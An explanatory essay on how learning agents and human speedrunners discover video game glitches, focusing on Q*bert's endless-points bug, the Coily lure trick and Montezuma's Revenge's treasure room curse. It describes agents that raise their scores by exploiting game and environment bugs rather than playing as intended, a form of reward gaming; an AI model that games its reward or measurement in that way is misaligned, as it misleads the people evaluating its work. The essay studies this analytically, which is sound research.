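# Game glitches found by learning agents and by human speedrunners

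## How players and learning agents find glitches

A glitch is behaviour that a video game's makers did not intend, caused by an error or gap in the game's code or simulated physics. For example, a character may pass through a wall, or a level may end as soon as it starts. Most players come across a few glitches and play on, but speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, look for them because passing through a wall can save minutes. Learning agents are programs that improve at a game by trial and error, guided by the score or some other number. They find glitches because they play far more than any person could and repeat whatever raises that number. Researchers have described several agents that score by exploiting programming errors, including one that found a near-endless supply of points in the Atari game Q*bert. The researchers sometimes add that no human had found the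 error before. The significance of that claim depends on how players and agents search, and on what anyone could know about who found the error first.

An exploit is a way of using a glitch, or an unforeseen consequence of the rules, to gain score, time or access. Many glitches lead to no exploit. In *Your glitch discoveries*, a thread on the forum of TASVideos, a site for tool-assisted runs, one player describes how running fast in the hurdles event of Track & Field II sometimes makes the computer's athletes pass straight through the hurdles, which looks odd but gives no advantage. An exploit also doesn't need a glitch. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained an agent on the Atari game Bank Heist and saw it collect the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. The bonus came back with each change of level, so this required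 no error in the code. The agent ended with a poor score, which shows that an exploit can be a poor strategy.

An experienced player in another TASVideos thread, *How exactly are glitches done in a TAS?*, attributes glitches to programmers' oversights and, more often, to combinations of game mechanics that the designers did not expect. Some combinations recur across games. In platform games, players can often use the knock-back from an enemy's hit as an extra push, or enter a wall and then shoot through the level as the game pushes the character out.

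### Where the error sits

The error behind a glitch can be in the original game, a port, an emulator or the training environment. A port is a version rebuilt for another machine, which brings new code and new mistakes. Q*bert, for example, began in the arcades before it reached the Atari 2600, the home console whose games most agents train on. An emulator is software that imitates a console so that its games run on another computer, and it can imitate the console wrongly. Agents usually play through a training environment, which turns the emulated game into pictures, permitted actions and rewards.

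Players care about these layers because they determine what counts as a fair run. A contributor to a Speedrun.com thread, *Definition of "tool assisted"*, considers a glitch legitimate if a person can reliably perform it on the original console with a standard controller, and a run tool-assisted if it uses a glitch that works reliably only on an emulator. Glitches can also behave differently on different real machines. One player in the TASVideos thread had known about a health glitch in the Game Boy game Daffy Duck: The Marvin Missions for more than five years before finding that its effects were far more severe on a Game Boy than on the Super Game Boy, an adapter that plays Game Boy cartridges on a Super Nintendo.

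Toromanoff and colleagues found a glitch by chance when they removed the usual time limit on play. BattleZone, and less often Yar's Revenge, got stuck, and even 20 hours of random actions neither scored a point nor ended the game. They attributed this to a bug in the emulator and thought other games probably had similar ones.

The clearest case of an error in the training environment occurs when a game's score passes one million. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the platform of that name, the ALE, which is built on Stella, an open-source Atari emulator. The ALE reads the score and typically computes the reward as the change in score from one frame (one of the 60 images the game draws each second) to the next. This works until the score counter runs out of digits. If the counter stands at 999,950 and the player earns 100 points, the screen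 shows 50, and the agent receives a reward of minus 999,900 for scoring.

Toromanoff and colleagues first noticed score rollover, where the game's score counter resets to zero, in Asterix. Their agent's scores climbed to one million and then dropped to seemingly random values between zero and a million, although the agent was playing almost perfectly. The same thing happened in Video Pinball and Defender. This is a problem for a benchmark because a worse agent can get a higher reported score. They correct for it by ignoring huge negative rewards, since no other reward in the 61 games they tested falls below minus 1,000.

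Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, had to patch the same limit before they could compare their agents on Montezuma's Revenge with the human world record of 1.2 million. With the patch, the agents given some game-specific knowledge averaged 1,731,645. The counter's limit is part of the game, and a person who sees it return to zero can add the missing million by hand. The penalty exists only in the ALE, where people playing on an Atari could not have encountered it, so it would be meaningless to say that an agent found it first.

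### How players work

*We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of speedrunning written for AI researchers. Competitive speedrunning developed in the 1990s around games such as DOOM, which offered target times and let players save a run as a small file of their inputs. The largest website, speedrun.com, now hosts over 5.4 million runs. Players compete within categories that each game's community negotiates. "Any%" means reaching the end by any means, while "100%" usually also requires most of the optional objectives. Super Mario 64, in which players collect stars, has separate categories for 120, 70, 16, 1 and 0 stars. Other categories ban techniques. "No Out Of Bounds", for example, bans tricks that push the character outside the level. The value of a glitch therefore depends on the category, since a way through a wall may allow much faster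 runs in one category and be banned in another.

Glitch hunters are players who look for glitches, often for others to use. They rely heavily on the tool-assisted speedrun, or TAS, which TASVideos describes as a pre-programmed series of inputs that software plays back the same way every time. Players build a TAS on an emulator, advancing one frame at a time, saving, rewinding and trying again. TASVideos' *Glossary of terms* treats this re-recording as the defining feature of tool assistance. A TAS can include frame-perfect tricks, which require an input on one exact frame. It also sets an upper limit for human runs, because the inputs of any faster human run could be written down as a new TAS. One TAS of Super Mario World uses precise movements to write code into the Super Nintendo's memory and then makes the console run it, which is called arbitrary code execution.

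Many of the finds in the TASVideos thread were accidents. A player of the Game Boy game Telefang was crossing a slow-running area when the in-game phone rang. The player paused to get rid of the call as quickly as possible, which triggered a glitch that skips to the end of the game. Other finds come from trying what worked in other games, which makes sense because, as Cook and colleagues point out, games often share engines or ways of doing things.

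The thread's founder, a TAS author called MUGG, searches more deliberately by making two things happen at the same time, such as dying and pausing, talking and reaching the edge of a room, or collecting an item and dying. In Bubble Ghost, he made the bubble burst just as it touched the trigger for the next room. It reappeared on the far side of the room it was still in, because the game had already updated the entrance where the bubble should appear. The method relies on a guess that programmers check events one at a time and forget that two can coincide.

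Emulators also let players watch the numbers in the console's memory. MUGG found ways into the walls of Trip World by watching the value for the character's horizontal speed and noticing that some enemies give a push lasting one frame. Players also read the program itself. Dwedit disassembled Dragon Warrior III, turning its machine code back into readable instructions, to learn how the Dead Party Glitch works.

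MUGG's account of Super Mario Land 2, a Game Boy game, shows players combining these methods. Other players had already found a "pipe glitch" that drops Mario into what they called the garbage area, where the game draws data from memory as if it were a level, so that each block on the screen stands for one memory address. Another player, andymac, supplied a map of the area and explained it, but repeatedly said that exploring it was useless. MUGG noticed that breaking blocks from a certain address onwards made the screen flash, lowered gravity or set the level scrolling. After more testing, he found an address, $A2D5, that can make the game finish as soon as a level starts or restarts, and a path through the garbage area to reach it.

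A related glitch in the same game took longer to work out. MUGG had known since about 2008 that rapid pausing could garble the map, and in 2011 he saw that pausing during slowdown could reset the game or create blocks above Mario's head. A player called Spikeman later explained that the bug sometimes made the console execute the contents of memory as if they were instructions. MUGG then arranged the memory, with help from another player, Masterjun, so that those instructions jumped to the routine that ends the game. MUGG sums up the method as "lots and lots and lots of testing and trial-and-error". That is a fair description of the early work, but the last step required knowledge of how the console runs code.

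Players occasionally find a glitch entirely or almost entirely by reasoning. One contributor knew that a mid-air attack in Sonic Advance cancels all horizontal speed. After looking at a level's layout, he reasoned that attacking just after hitting a diagonal bumper would leave only the upward speed, which gave him a shortcut. He calls it more of an exploit than a glitch.

### How a learning agent searches

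A learning agent starts without any of this knowledge. Nobody tells it the rules, or that a shape on the screen is a ladder. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard description, in which an agent acts one step at a time and aims to make its total reward as large as possible. On an Atari game, the agent typically receives the screen image, picks one of the joystick's 18 actions, and gets the points it has just gained as its reward. Its early choices are close to random. One game from start to finish is an episode, and over many episodes the training procedure gradually adjusts the agent so that behaviour that brought more reward becomes more likely. Some randomness remains, so the agent keeps trying variations of what it already does.

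Toromanoff and colleagues gave each agent 200 million frames of each game. That is about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second, and the computer ran it in less than a week.

An agent finds a glitch when a variation in its play happens to trigger the error. If reward follows, the actions that led there become more likely, and after enough episodes the agent triggers the error regularly. The reward doesn't distinguish points gained through a programming mistake from points gained through good play. A glitch that earns no reward is not reinforced, however spectacular it looks. A glitch that needs long preparation without any reward on the way, like MUGG's path through the garbage area, is very hard for a simple agent to reach. In Kangaroo, Toromanoff and colleagues' agents learned to collect easy rewards on the first level and never tried to move on to the next. Some training methods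 widen the search by rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, and Ecoffet and colleagues' method keeps an archive of places reached and explores onward from them. In both cases the researchers decide what counts as unfamiliar.

### What keeps agents from known glitches

Agents cannot find many of the glitches that speedrunners routinely use, however long they train, because of how researchers set up the task. Cook and colleagues note that an environment gives the agent a list of permitted moves, and researchers may trim that list to the sensible ones, which can remove the input a glitch requires. Speedrunners of Resident Evil 7 open the graphics menu several times during a run to change the cap on frames per second, but Cook and colleagues know of no game-playing agent that has ever had access to a game's settings. The ALE's 18 joystick actions also leave out inputs such as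 switching off a wireless controller, which one contributor to the TASVideos thread found could send his tank forward at double speed in the Atari game Combat.

Timing also limits which glitches agents can perform. Super Mario Bros. runs at 59.97 frames per second, while agents in the Mario AI Competition, a contest for programs that play a Mario-like game, made 25 decisions a second. Cook and colleagues conclude that such an agent could not perform a frame-perfect trick in the original game. That is slightly too strong, since a decision might happen to fall on the right frame, but an agent that holds each choice for two or three frames cannot press a button on one frame and release it on the next. Atari agents commonly act even less often, once every four or five frames, or 15 or 12 times a second.

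Researchers have also made exact timing unreliable on purpose. The ALE is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same game, and an agent could score well by memorising one sequence. To prevent this, Machado and colleagues proposed "sticky actions", in which the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. Toromanoff and colleagues set the probability of a repeat at one quarter. At that setting, a trick that needs ten changes of input, each on an exact frame, gets all ten on time in roughly 6 per cent of attempts. Sticky actions are a sensible guard against rote learning, but they also make many of the precisely timed tricks in a TAS unreliable.

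Agents often do not play the original game. Programs in the Pac-Man competitions of the 2010s could never reach the arcade game's "kill screen", the level at which it breaks down, because they played a researcher's reimplementation that lacked the error. Cook and colleagues see a difference of purpose behind all this. Researchers have mostly wanted realistic opponents, models of average players, or high scores from recognisable play, and they sometimes adjust an agent to keep it away from odd behaviour.

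Newer set-ups lift some of these limits. Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026), in *SpeedrunBench*, tested agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in nine games. In their offline settings, the agent writes out the inputs for a whole run frame by frame, software replays them, and the agent edits them and tries again, usually for 200 rounds. This is close to how a TAS author works, and the agent's decision rate no longer matters. Even with control over every frame, no agent reached a human world record. The closest runs, in the open-source platform game SuperTux, took 118 per cent of the record time. Communities spend years on a single game, so the result does not settle what such agents could do with more rounds.

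### Seen, repeatable, explained

People can know about a glitch in three ways: someone has seen it, someone can trigger it at will, or someone can explain why it happens. Often only one or two of these are true. One player in the TASVideos thread once fell to the bottom of the screen in Sonic Advance and stayed there, and has not managed to do it again in more than a decade. The Super Mario Land 2 pause glitch was seen in 2011 but not explained until Spikeman worked out what the console was executing.

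A glitch that works every time in a recording may not work under slightly different conditions. One tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) of Beauty and the Beast for the Nintendo Entertainment System uses a double hit on a boss, which the run's creator does not understand. The published run shows the hit every time because the file holds the same inputs, but when he slightly improved his movement on the stairs before the fight, he could no longer produce it. Replaying a recording is a much weaker achievement than triggering a glitch from any position, and the same holds for an agent that has learned a fixed sequence in a deterministic emulator. The set of glitches that people can repeat also changes over time. Cook and colleagues note that players of Super Mario Bros. once considered many tricks "TAS-only", or beyond human ability, and later performed some of them through better skill or an easier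 setup.

If an agent triggers a glitch in every episode, that is about as good evidence of repeatability as a person triggering it reliably. It doesn't explain the glitch, so someone still has to read the code or experiment to find the cause. It is harder to establish that no human had seen the glitch earlier, because even a thorough search can miss an old forum post that proves someone had.

Players are careful about claiming to have found a glitch first. A TAS author who has hunted glitches in the Castlevania and Rayman games writes that "it's always possible that other people discovered these glitches before me", and thinks Gex 3 speedrunners may have found some of his independently. Records also disappear. Another contributor found an instant-kill glitch in Wizards & Warriors III after a web page led him to believe, wrongly, that the final fight required every costume in the game, and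 he can no longer find the page. Many sightings are never recorded. MUGG first saw the glitch that eventually let players skip half of Mario & Luigi: Superstar Saga while playing around during a livestream, but he did not know what had happened and dismissed it. His sighting would have left no useful record if he had not come across the glitch again while building a TAS.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a "previously undocumented bug" in Montezuma's Revenge that a search program found while exploring. A character who touches a certain platform while carrying a key loses the key and collects points. "Undocumented" refers to written records, and it is about the strongest claim anyone can defend. Claiming that no player had ever seen the bug would require evidence about what thousands of people saw while playing at home in the 1980s. That claim is somewhat more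 plausible when a large community has studied the game for decades, or when the trigger takes inputs that no casual player would make. For an old cartridge game with few dedicated players, finding no mention of a bug on forums is weak evidence of whether anyone had seen it.

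## Q*bert: the endless-points bug

The best-known claim that an agent found a bug unknown to people concerns the Atari 2600 version of Q*bert. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) described a program that finished the first level, kept jumping around when the level should have ended, and collected close to a million points. They did not know why the game allowed this. Several news sites reported that no human player had ever found the bug. Players on an Atari forum then remembered having seen it before, worked out how to trigger it on a real console, and proposed a cause.

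The player hops a character around a pyramid of cubes, and each cube changes colour when the character lands on it. According to the cartridge's instruction booklet, Parker Brothers' *Q*bert* (1983), every cube that reaches the target colour earns 25 points, and completing the pyramid ends the round and earns a bonus of 3,100. The main enemy is Coily, a snake that chases the character. The intended way to get rid of him is to wait until he is close and then hop onto a flying disc beside the pyramid. The disc carries the character to safety while Coily falls, which earns 500 points. A player who hops off the pyramid anywhere else loses a life. The player starts with four lives and gains another after the first five rounds, then one for every four rounds after that.

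### Training by evolution strategies

Researchers at OpenAI had recently shown that a specialised form of evolution strategies could compete with reinforcement learning on Atari games. Chrabaszcz and his co-authors at the University of Freiburg wanted to know whether a basic form from the 1970s would do as well, and tested both on eight games.

Their agent is a neural network with about 1.7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Its input is a stack of four recent screen images, and its output is a joystick action, which it holds for four frames. It always takes the action it rates highest, so it has no randomness of its own. Training starts from random parameters and repeats these steps:

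1. Make 798 copies of the network and add a small random change to every parameter of every copy.
2. Let each copy play one game from start to finish, and record its score.
3. Rank the copies by score and keep the random changes of the best 50.
4. Average those 50 changes, giving more weight to the better copies, and add the average to the network.

The copy ranked i has a weight proportional to log(50.5) − log(i), so the best copy contributes about 8.2 per cent of the average, the tenth 3.4 per cent and the fiftieth 0.02 per cent. Because the weights depend only on rank, a copy that scored a million points by chance would have no more influence than one that came first by 25 points. A single lucky game therefore could not make the network exploit the bug. The network could learn to exploit it only if, after the slight shift, it produced more copies that triggered the bug, until they filled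 the top 50.

This method uses only the final score, without identifying which moves earned the points, and a random change to the parameters alters how a copy plays from the first move to the last. The Freiburg group also let each game run through all the lives, so that the agent could learn strategies that span several of them. Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes reduce large rewards, but the group left them at full size, so killing Coily counted for 20 times as much as changing a cube.

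They did three training runs for each combination of game and method, each on 400 processors for 10 hours. One processor tested the current network while each of the other 399 played two copies of the game. They also saved the network after two hours or one billion frames, whichever came first. One billion frames is about 193 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second, or five times what Toromanoff and colleagues gave their agents. At a billion frames every two hours, a full run would come to about five billion frames, or more than two and a half years of play.

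Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested each finished network on 30 games. These are the mean scores for Q*bert, with the three runs of each method in order of score:

| Method and stage | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic strategy, early save | 8,000 | 6,625 | 5,850 |
| Basic strategy, full run | 263,242 | 16,673 | 5,137 |
| OpenAI's strategy, early save | 8,275 | 1,400 | 1,250 |
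| OpenAI's strategy, full run | 12,775 | 5,075 | 4,300 |

Only one of the six full runs produced an enormous score, and no network had one at the early save. So the bug was hard to find even for this method, and the networks learned to exploit it late, if at all.

Almost none of the 30 test scores were near the mean of 263,242. The best network scored low in 22 games, so the other eight must have averaged close to a million points each. The total for all 30 games is about 7.9 million, which gives those eight an average of 987,000 if the low games scored nothing, or 960,000 if the low games averaged 10,000. The reported standard deviation of 433,050 fits this split, since it implies that the two groups' averages were a little under a million apart. Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute the ceiling to their limit of 25,000 steps per game, which is about 28 minutes of play if a step is one decision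 lasting four frames. Without the limit, the score would presumably have kept rising.

The network was the same in all 30 games and the emulator is deterministic, so the games differed only in how many idle actions, up to 30, the researchers inserted at the start. In most cases the delay did not change the score, and all six early networks and all three full networks trained with OpenAI's method got the same score in all 30 games. For the network that used the bug, the delay kept the bug from occurring in most games. The agent had learned a way of playing that set off the bug from some starting points, which is closer to replaying a recording than to triggering a glitch at will.

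### Luring Coily off the pyramid

The million-point bug was one of two odd solutions that the basic strategy found in this game. In the other, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the pyramid. It waited until Coily was right beside it and jumped off the edge, and Coily jumped after it and died. This earned points, and the agent kept repeating it.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues thought that the agent lost a life each time and that killing Coily earned enough points for a new one. But according to the booklet, players earn extra lives by completing rounds, not by scoring points. Players had a simpler explanation, that the player doesn't lose a life in the fall. Atari Compendium's *Q*BERT*, a list of the cartridge's bugs and tricks, credits Tom E. Swingle with a jump off the right-hand side of the top cube while Coily follows closely. The player can repeat the trick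 on the first pyramid until the score counter rolls over at 100,000, which takes about 200 Coilys at 500 points each.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes whose many co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, later acknowledged that the trick "turned out to be a known bug" and that the player does not lose a life. The agent's version differs slightly from Swingle's because the agent jumped off to the left, from the left-hand cube near the top. Atari Compendium lists it as a separate but similar bug and credits it to the Freiburg group.

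In a thread that mckafka99 (2018) opened on the AtariAge forum the day after the news broke, another player, FujiSkunk, described two ways of luring Coily. In the less reliable one, the player gets Coily onto the top cube, then hops down to the bottom, always crossing the gap that splits the pyramid roughly in half. Given enough chances, Coily jumps to his death. The other is essentially Swingle's jump, and FujiSkunk wrote that it works every time.

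This is a fairly clear case of independent discovery, since the network began with random parameters and had no access to anything players had written. The scores also easily explain how it found the trick. Hopping off the pyramid is one of the most common mistakes bad players make, and a copy of the network that did so with Coily next to it would have finished 500 points ahead of one that did so without Coily nearby. A person could find the trick by the same accident, and would notice at once that they had not lost a life.

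Players also knew a trick that Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not report their agent using. If the character jumps towards Coily or a red ball just as the enemy is about to move towards it, the two pass through each other. According to Atari Compendium, it is difficult to die once you have learned the timing. A commenter on Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs* (2018) was surprised that the agent hadn't used the trick, and explained that enemies in this version disappear from one cube and appear on the next, without travelling between them. In mckafka99's thread, a player called Atarian7 claimed to get infinite points by passing enemies in mid-air.

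Reaction time is unlikely to be the reason, since the agent could change its action 15 times a second, which should be fast enough for a trick that people perform by eye. Passing through an enemy earns nothing at the time and helps only if the agent then uses the extra time well, whereas luring Coily earns 500 points right away. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw their method settle for easy points in other games too. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent from most runs dived to the bottom and shot left and right, occasionally hitting something, until it ran out of oxygen.

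### Playing on after the level ends

The endless-points bug begins when the agent completes the first pyramid. Normally the character stops, the game awards the bonus and a new pyramid appears. In the Freiburg group's video, the character keeps hopping from cube to cube, seemingly at random. The cubes blink, no new pyramid appears, and the score climbs rapidly until the time limit. Kotaku Australia described it as the end of the level repeating indefinitely and adding to the score each time. An agent would need to complete well over 200 pyramids, at 3,100 points each plus the value of the cubes, to earn as much.

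The on-screen score returns to zero after 99,999, so a television would not show a score near a million. The total comes from the training environment, which must have read an extra digit or allowed for the rollover. Otherwise, the usual rollover penalty would have kept the total below 100,000.

When the video appeared, many experienced players thought the emulator was at fault. In a thread that LS650 (2018) started on AtariAge on 28 February, Atariboy found it hard to believe that a program had thrown away three lives by jumping off the bottom row, finished the pyramid on its last life and then triggered something nobody had seen. He had seen similar oddities on a modern imitation of the Atari console, including a Battlezone game that continued after his last life. Commenters on Slashdot also suspected the emulator. In mckafka99's thread, R.Cade tried to move after completing the level and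 couldn't. Another member, stephena, identified the emulator as an old version of Stella. The suspicion was reasonable because emulators do have bugs of this kind.

Four weeks later, a player called gsampson35 triggered the bug on his own console and posted a video of it. He said to follow the agent's pattern and then, when the level ends, pause for a split second before moving. The character can then hop around on the bottom two rows. The bug is therefore in the cartridge's program and was not introduced by the emulator. Kotaku Australia reported later in 2018 that players had also reproduced it in tool-assisted runs.

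Atari Compendium adds details that the Freiburg group did not have, and credits Scott Stilphen and Glen Sampson alongside the researchers. Without the short pause, a red Coily appears, the empty pyramid ends and the next round starts as usual, both on a real cartridge and in Stella. To climb above the bottom rows, the player must jump while the cube under the character is blue. Hopping onto the remaining disc at the lower left returns the game to normal play. If the character reaches the top, a black Coily and garbled graphics appear and the round resets.

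Within about a month of the announcement, players understood the trigger better than the researchers did and could use it more flexibly than the agent, which failed from most starting points. But they needed the agent's recording to work it out. R.Cade's attempt failed because he knew only that the trick involved moving after the level, not where the character had to be or how long to wait.

### Had anyone met it before?

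Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the agent had discovered an in-game bug and that its scores were unprecedented, but they made no claim about human players. The press made stronger claims. BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game* reported that no human player "is believed to have ever uncovered the tricks it used to win". CinemaBlend ran the headline *An AI Has Discovered A Never Before Found Q-Bert Glitch*, and both Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack* and Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive* used the words "previously unknown". The BBC was wrong about the Coily trick, which it included among the "tricks".

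The expert in these stories was Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the arcade game. He told the BBC that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" but that he didn't think it would happen in the arcade version. He added that he was not familiar with the port's code. Knight, in *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q*bert bug*, reported the same reservation from Davis's comments on Twitter. Pixelated Arcade's *Q*bert* credits a different programmer, Dave Hampton, with the Atari 2600 version. Neither the BBC nor Knight quoted him.

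Lehman and colleagues also call the endless-points bug previously unknown, and add that developers of another version were unaware of it. This is weak evidence that nobody had found the bug, because those developers worked on different code and had no reason to know about it. Even the programmer of the port would probably not have known, since programmers usually fix the bugs they know about. The people most likely to have come across the bug were those who had played the cartridge for hundreds of hours.

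Most of the players who commented had never seen the bug, including Supergun, who had played the cartridge heavily in its day. Two others had seen it. On 1 March 2018, a member called Mr SQL wrote in LS650's thread that he had seen "this mode" once on real hardware and wasn't sure how he had triggered it. The next day, in mckafka99's thread, FujiSkunk wrote that it had happened to him often enough that he knew it was a bug in the game and not a hardware fault, but he could never get it to happen consistently. He used to tug on the joystick while the end-of-level bonus was still counting, so that he could move as soon as the next level started. Sometimes the character would instead jump off the bottom of the pyramid and die, and the next level would then start in a radically different colour. He was pretty sure that Coily had to be on the board when the level ended.

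Both players wrote after the video was public, and neither pointed to anything written earlier. People who have just watched a strange event can easily persuade themselves that they saw something like it 30 years ago, so Mr SQL's single sentence is weak evidence. FujiSkunk's account is stronger because it contains details he couldn't have taken from the paper, such as the joystick movements during the bonus, the presence of Coily and the changed colour of the next level. He also doubted another member's guess that being on the last life mattered. When gsampson35 reproduced the bug a few weeks later, it did depend on the time just after the end of the level, and the character was confined to the bottom rows, where it is easy to hop off the edge by accident.

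So at least one person had likely met the bug at home, probably many times. But FujiSkunk couldn't trigger it at will, and there is no record of anyone who could before 2018. His character always died before he could do anything with the bug, and he did not think he had ever noticed the extra bonus points that made it valuable.

The agent got further because of what happened after the accident, not because of the amount of play. Five billion frames is about 23,000 hours, which a thousand owners of the cartridge would get through in a day each, and owners must have played far more than that in total. Both FujiSkunk and the agent were moving the joystick at a moment when most players wait, he because he was impatient and the agent because it chooses an action every four frames whatever is on the screen. When the bug surprised FujiSkunk, he lost a life, went on to the next level, and had no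 way to return to the exact position that had caused it. When it happened to one of the 798 copies of the agent, the extra points moved that copy up the ranking, its random changes went into the next network, and the next 798 copies played from nearly identical starts, without anyone needing to notice that the game had gone wrong or even that the level had ended.

### Why the bonus never runs out

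Several AtariAge members hoped someone would read the cartridge's machine code and find the cause, and one of them, kisrael, was still asking in August 2018. The only detailed answer came in July 2020, when ChildOfCv posted a theory in LS650's thread.

The theory is based on how the program arranges its memory. At the end of a round, a number stored at address $D0 counts down while the game awards the bonus, and the round ends when it reaches zero. Just before that address, the program keeps a list of the horizontal positions of the objects that fall down the pyramid, arranged by row. The pyramid has six rows, so if the program tried to record an object in a seventh, it would write past the end of the list and change the number at $D0.

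Coily could reach a seventh row because of how the program times his hops. A counter runs down during each hop. At 7, the program picks Coily's next cube, one step closer to the character, and at 0 it moves him there. Any value above 14 makes him stand still, and at the end of a round the program sets the counter to 32 to freeze him. If the round ends after the program has picked a cube but before it has moved him, the counter runs down from 32, passes 7 a second time, and the program adds another step to the one already picked. Coily then moves two cubes at once. Players may have seen this double hop in ordinary play, typically after the character catches the green ball, which freezes enemies in the same way.

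In the agent's game, the round ended with the character on the bottom row and Coily just above. ChildOfCv guesses that a double hop carried Coily through the bottom row into a seventh row, which doesn't exist. From then on, the program would keep writing Coily's horizontal position over the bonus countdown, so the countdown could never reach zero and the bonus would never stop. This would also explain why Coily vanishes from the screen but can still be heard, since the program plays his noise when it picks his move, not when he lands. He stays there because the program has no vertical position for a seventh row and cannot work out which way to move him toward the character.

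The theory also fits some evidence that ChildOfCv did not mention. FujiSkunk had been pretty sure that Coily needed to be on the board. The theory would also explain the short pause. The program picks Coily's extra step by comparing his position with the character's, so the character has to be below him when the counter passes 7 for the second time. A player who hopped upwards without pausing would send Coily the wrong way. But the theory doesn't obviously explain why the character can climb only from a blue cube, or why a disc brings the game back to normal.

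ChildOfCv called the idea "just a theory" and had not yet reproduced the bug on a system that shows the contents of memory. A simple test would be to trigger the bug in an emulator that displays memory and check whether the number at $D0 keeps changing to match Coily's position. ChildOfCv asked for a saved state from a game in which the bug was running, but nobody replied in the thread, and nobody seems to have published such a test since.

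## Montezuma's Revenge: bugs found by players, by agents and by both

Players learned of the endless-points bug in Q*bert from a researcher's video and worked backwards from it. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Parker Brothers cartridge for the Atari 2600, players had listed one endless source of points before a search program came across it. A speedrunner and an agent separately began dying on purpose to save time. In 2026, two researchers reported a bug in the game that they called previously undocumented.

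In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player guides an explorer called Panama Joe through the rooms of a ruined temple. *Submission #6398* (Lobsterzelda, 2019), the notes to a tool-assisted run on TASVideos, describes the game's rules and layout. Monsters, laser gates and lava kill Joe in one hit. Falling to the floor also kills him, so he has to use ladders and vines. Each level ends in a treasure room at the bottom left of the map, behind two locked doors. Joe needs a key for each of these doors and another to leave the starting room. In the treasure room, he has a few seconds to collect treasure before he falls through the floor into the next level. After the third level, the game repeats that level almost unchanged.

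### Why the game is hard for agents

Reinforcement learning depends on reward, and in Montezuma's Revenge an agent may have to make hundreds of precise moves between rewards. An agent that starts with random moves usually dies before it scores, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) collected earlier results on the game. Standard reinforcement learning methods scored 2,500 points or fewer and never finished the first level, even with up to 22 billion frames, more than 11 years of continuous play. A planning program that could try out moves inside the emulator before choosing one scored nothing. Methods that reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations did better, and the best averaged about 11,500 points.

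Ecoffet and his co-authors, then at Uber AI Labs, suspected that two problems were limiting the bonus methods. They called the first detachment. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes, explores half of the west one, then happens to enter the east one and explores all of it. The bonus for the first half of the west maze has run out, so nothing draws the agent back to where it stopped, and by then the network has probably forgotten the way. The second problem, derailment, arises because agents explore by adding random moves to what they already do. If reaching a promising place takes a long, exact sequence of moves, the random moves will usually kill the agent on the way.

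### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore deals with both problems by keeping a record of the places it has reached. This archive stores each situation with the actions that led to it, the score at that point and a saved copy of the emulator's state. Since two screens rarely match exactly, the program groups similar ones. It shrinks the screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness, and counts all situations that produce the same small image as one "cell". The archive begins with only the opening position, and the program then repeats four steps:

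1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring cells that it has rarely chosen or visited.
2. Return to that cell by loading the saved state, as a TAS author would.
3. Explore from there with 100 random joystick actions, which take nearly seven seconds of play. At each step there is a 95 per cent chance of repeating the previous action.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the program has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, replace the old entry.

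This phase uses no neural network, and the program doesn't learn to play. It produces a fixed list of inputs, which works only if the emulator behaves identically every time. A second phase uses the backward algorithm, published by Tim Salimans and Richard Chen in 2018, to turn such lists into an agent that can cope with variation. Training starts near the end of the recorded run and continues until the network scores at least as well from there as the recording did. The starting point then moves a little earlier, and the process repeats until it reaches the beginning of the game. Sticky actions and random delays in this phase are meant to stop the network from simply memorising the inputs.

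Ecoffet and his colleagues ran the first phase 100 times. Each run lasted 1.2 billion frames, or more than seven months of continuous play. The program finished level one in 57 runs, after an average of 640 million frames, which took about 11 hours on a single machine. After the second phase, the networks averaged 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for human experts.

### The treasure room curse

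Players can stay in the treasure room using a trick that Atari Compendium's *Montezuma's Revenge* credits to Enrique Rodriguez and calls a "curse". On entering the room, the player keeps pushing against the right-hand side, where Joe came in, until the music stops. Joe then doesn't fall through the floor, and the player can collect treasure indefinitely, even until the score counter rolls over at one million, which takes up to 1,000 gems at 1,000 points each. However, Joe can never leave the room, so the player can't reach the next level.

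Go-Explore found the same bug. In 51 of the 57 runs that finished level one, the highest-scoring sequence of actions used it. Ecoffet and colleagues describe it as a little-known bug, use the players' name for it and cite the Compendium's list of Atari secrets.

Most glitches that need a long, deliberate input are hard to find with random moves, but the program's way of exploring suits this one. The player has to hold the joystick in one direction, and the program repeats its previous action 95 per cent of the time. If the music lasts five seconds, or 75 decisions, a program that has begun to push right would keep pushing throughout about 2 per cent of the time. That is enough, because it can reload the treasure room as often as needed.

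Every gem raises the score, so the program keeps reaching the treasure room's cells with better scores and replacing their entries in the archive. Each replacement also resets the count of how often the program has chosen that cell, which makes the program more likely to choose it again. The researchers had a sensible reason for the reset, since a better way of reaching a cell may open up new possibilities, but in a room with endless gems the reset keeps bringing the search back to the same place.

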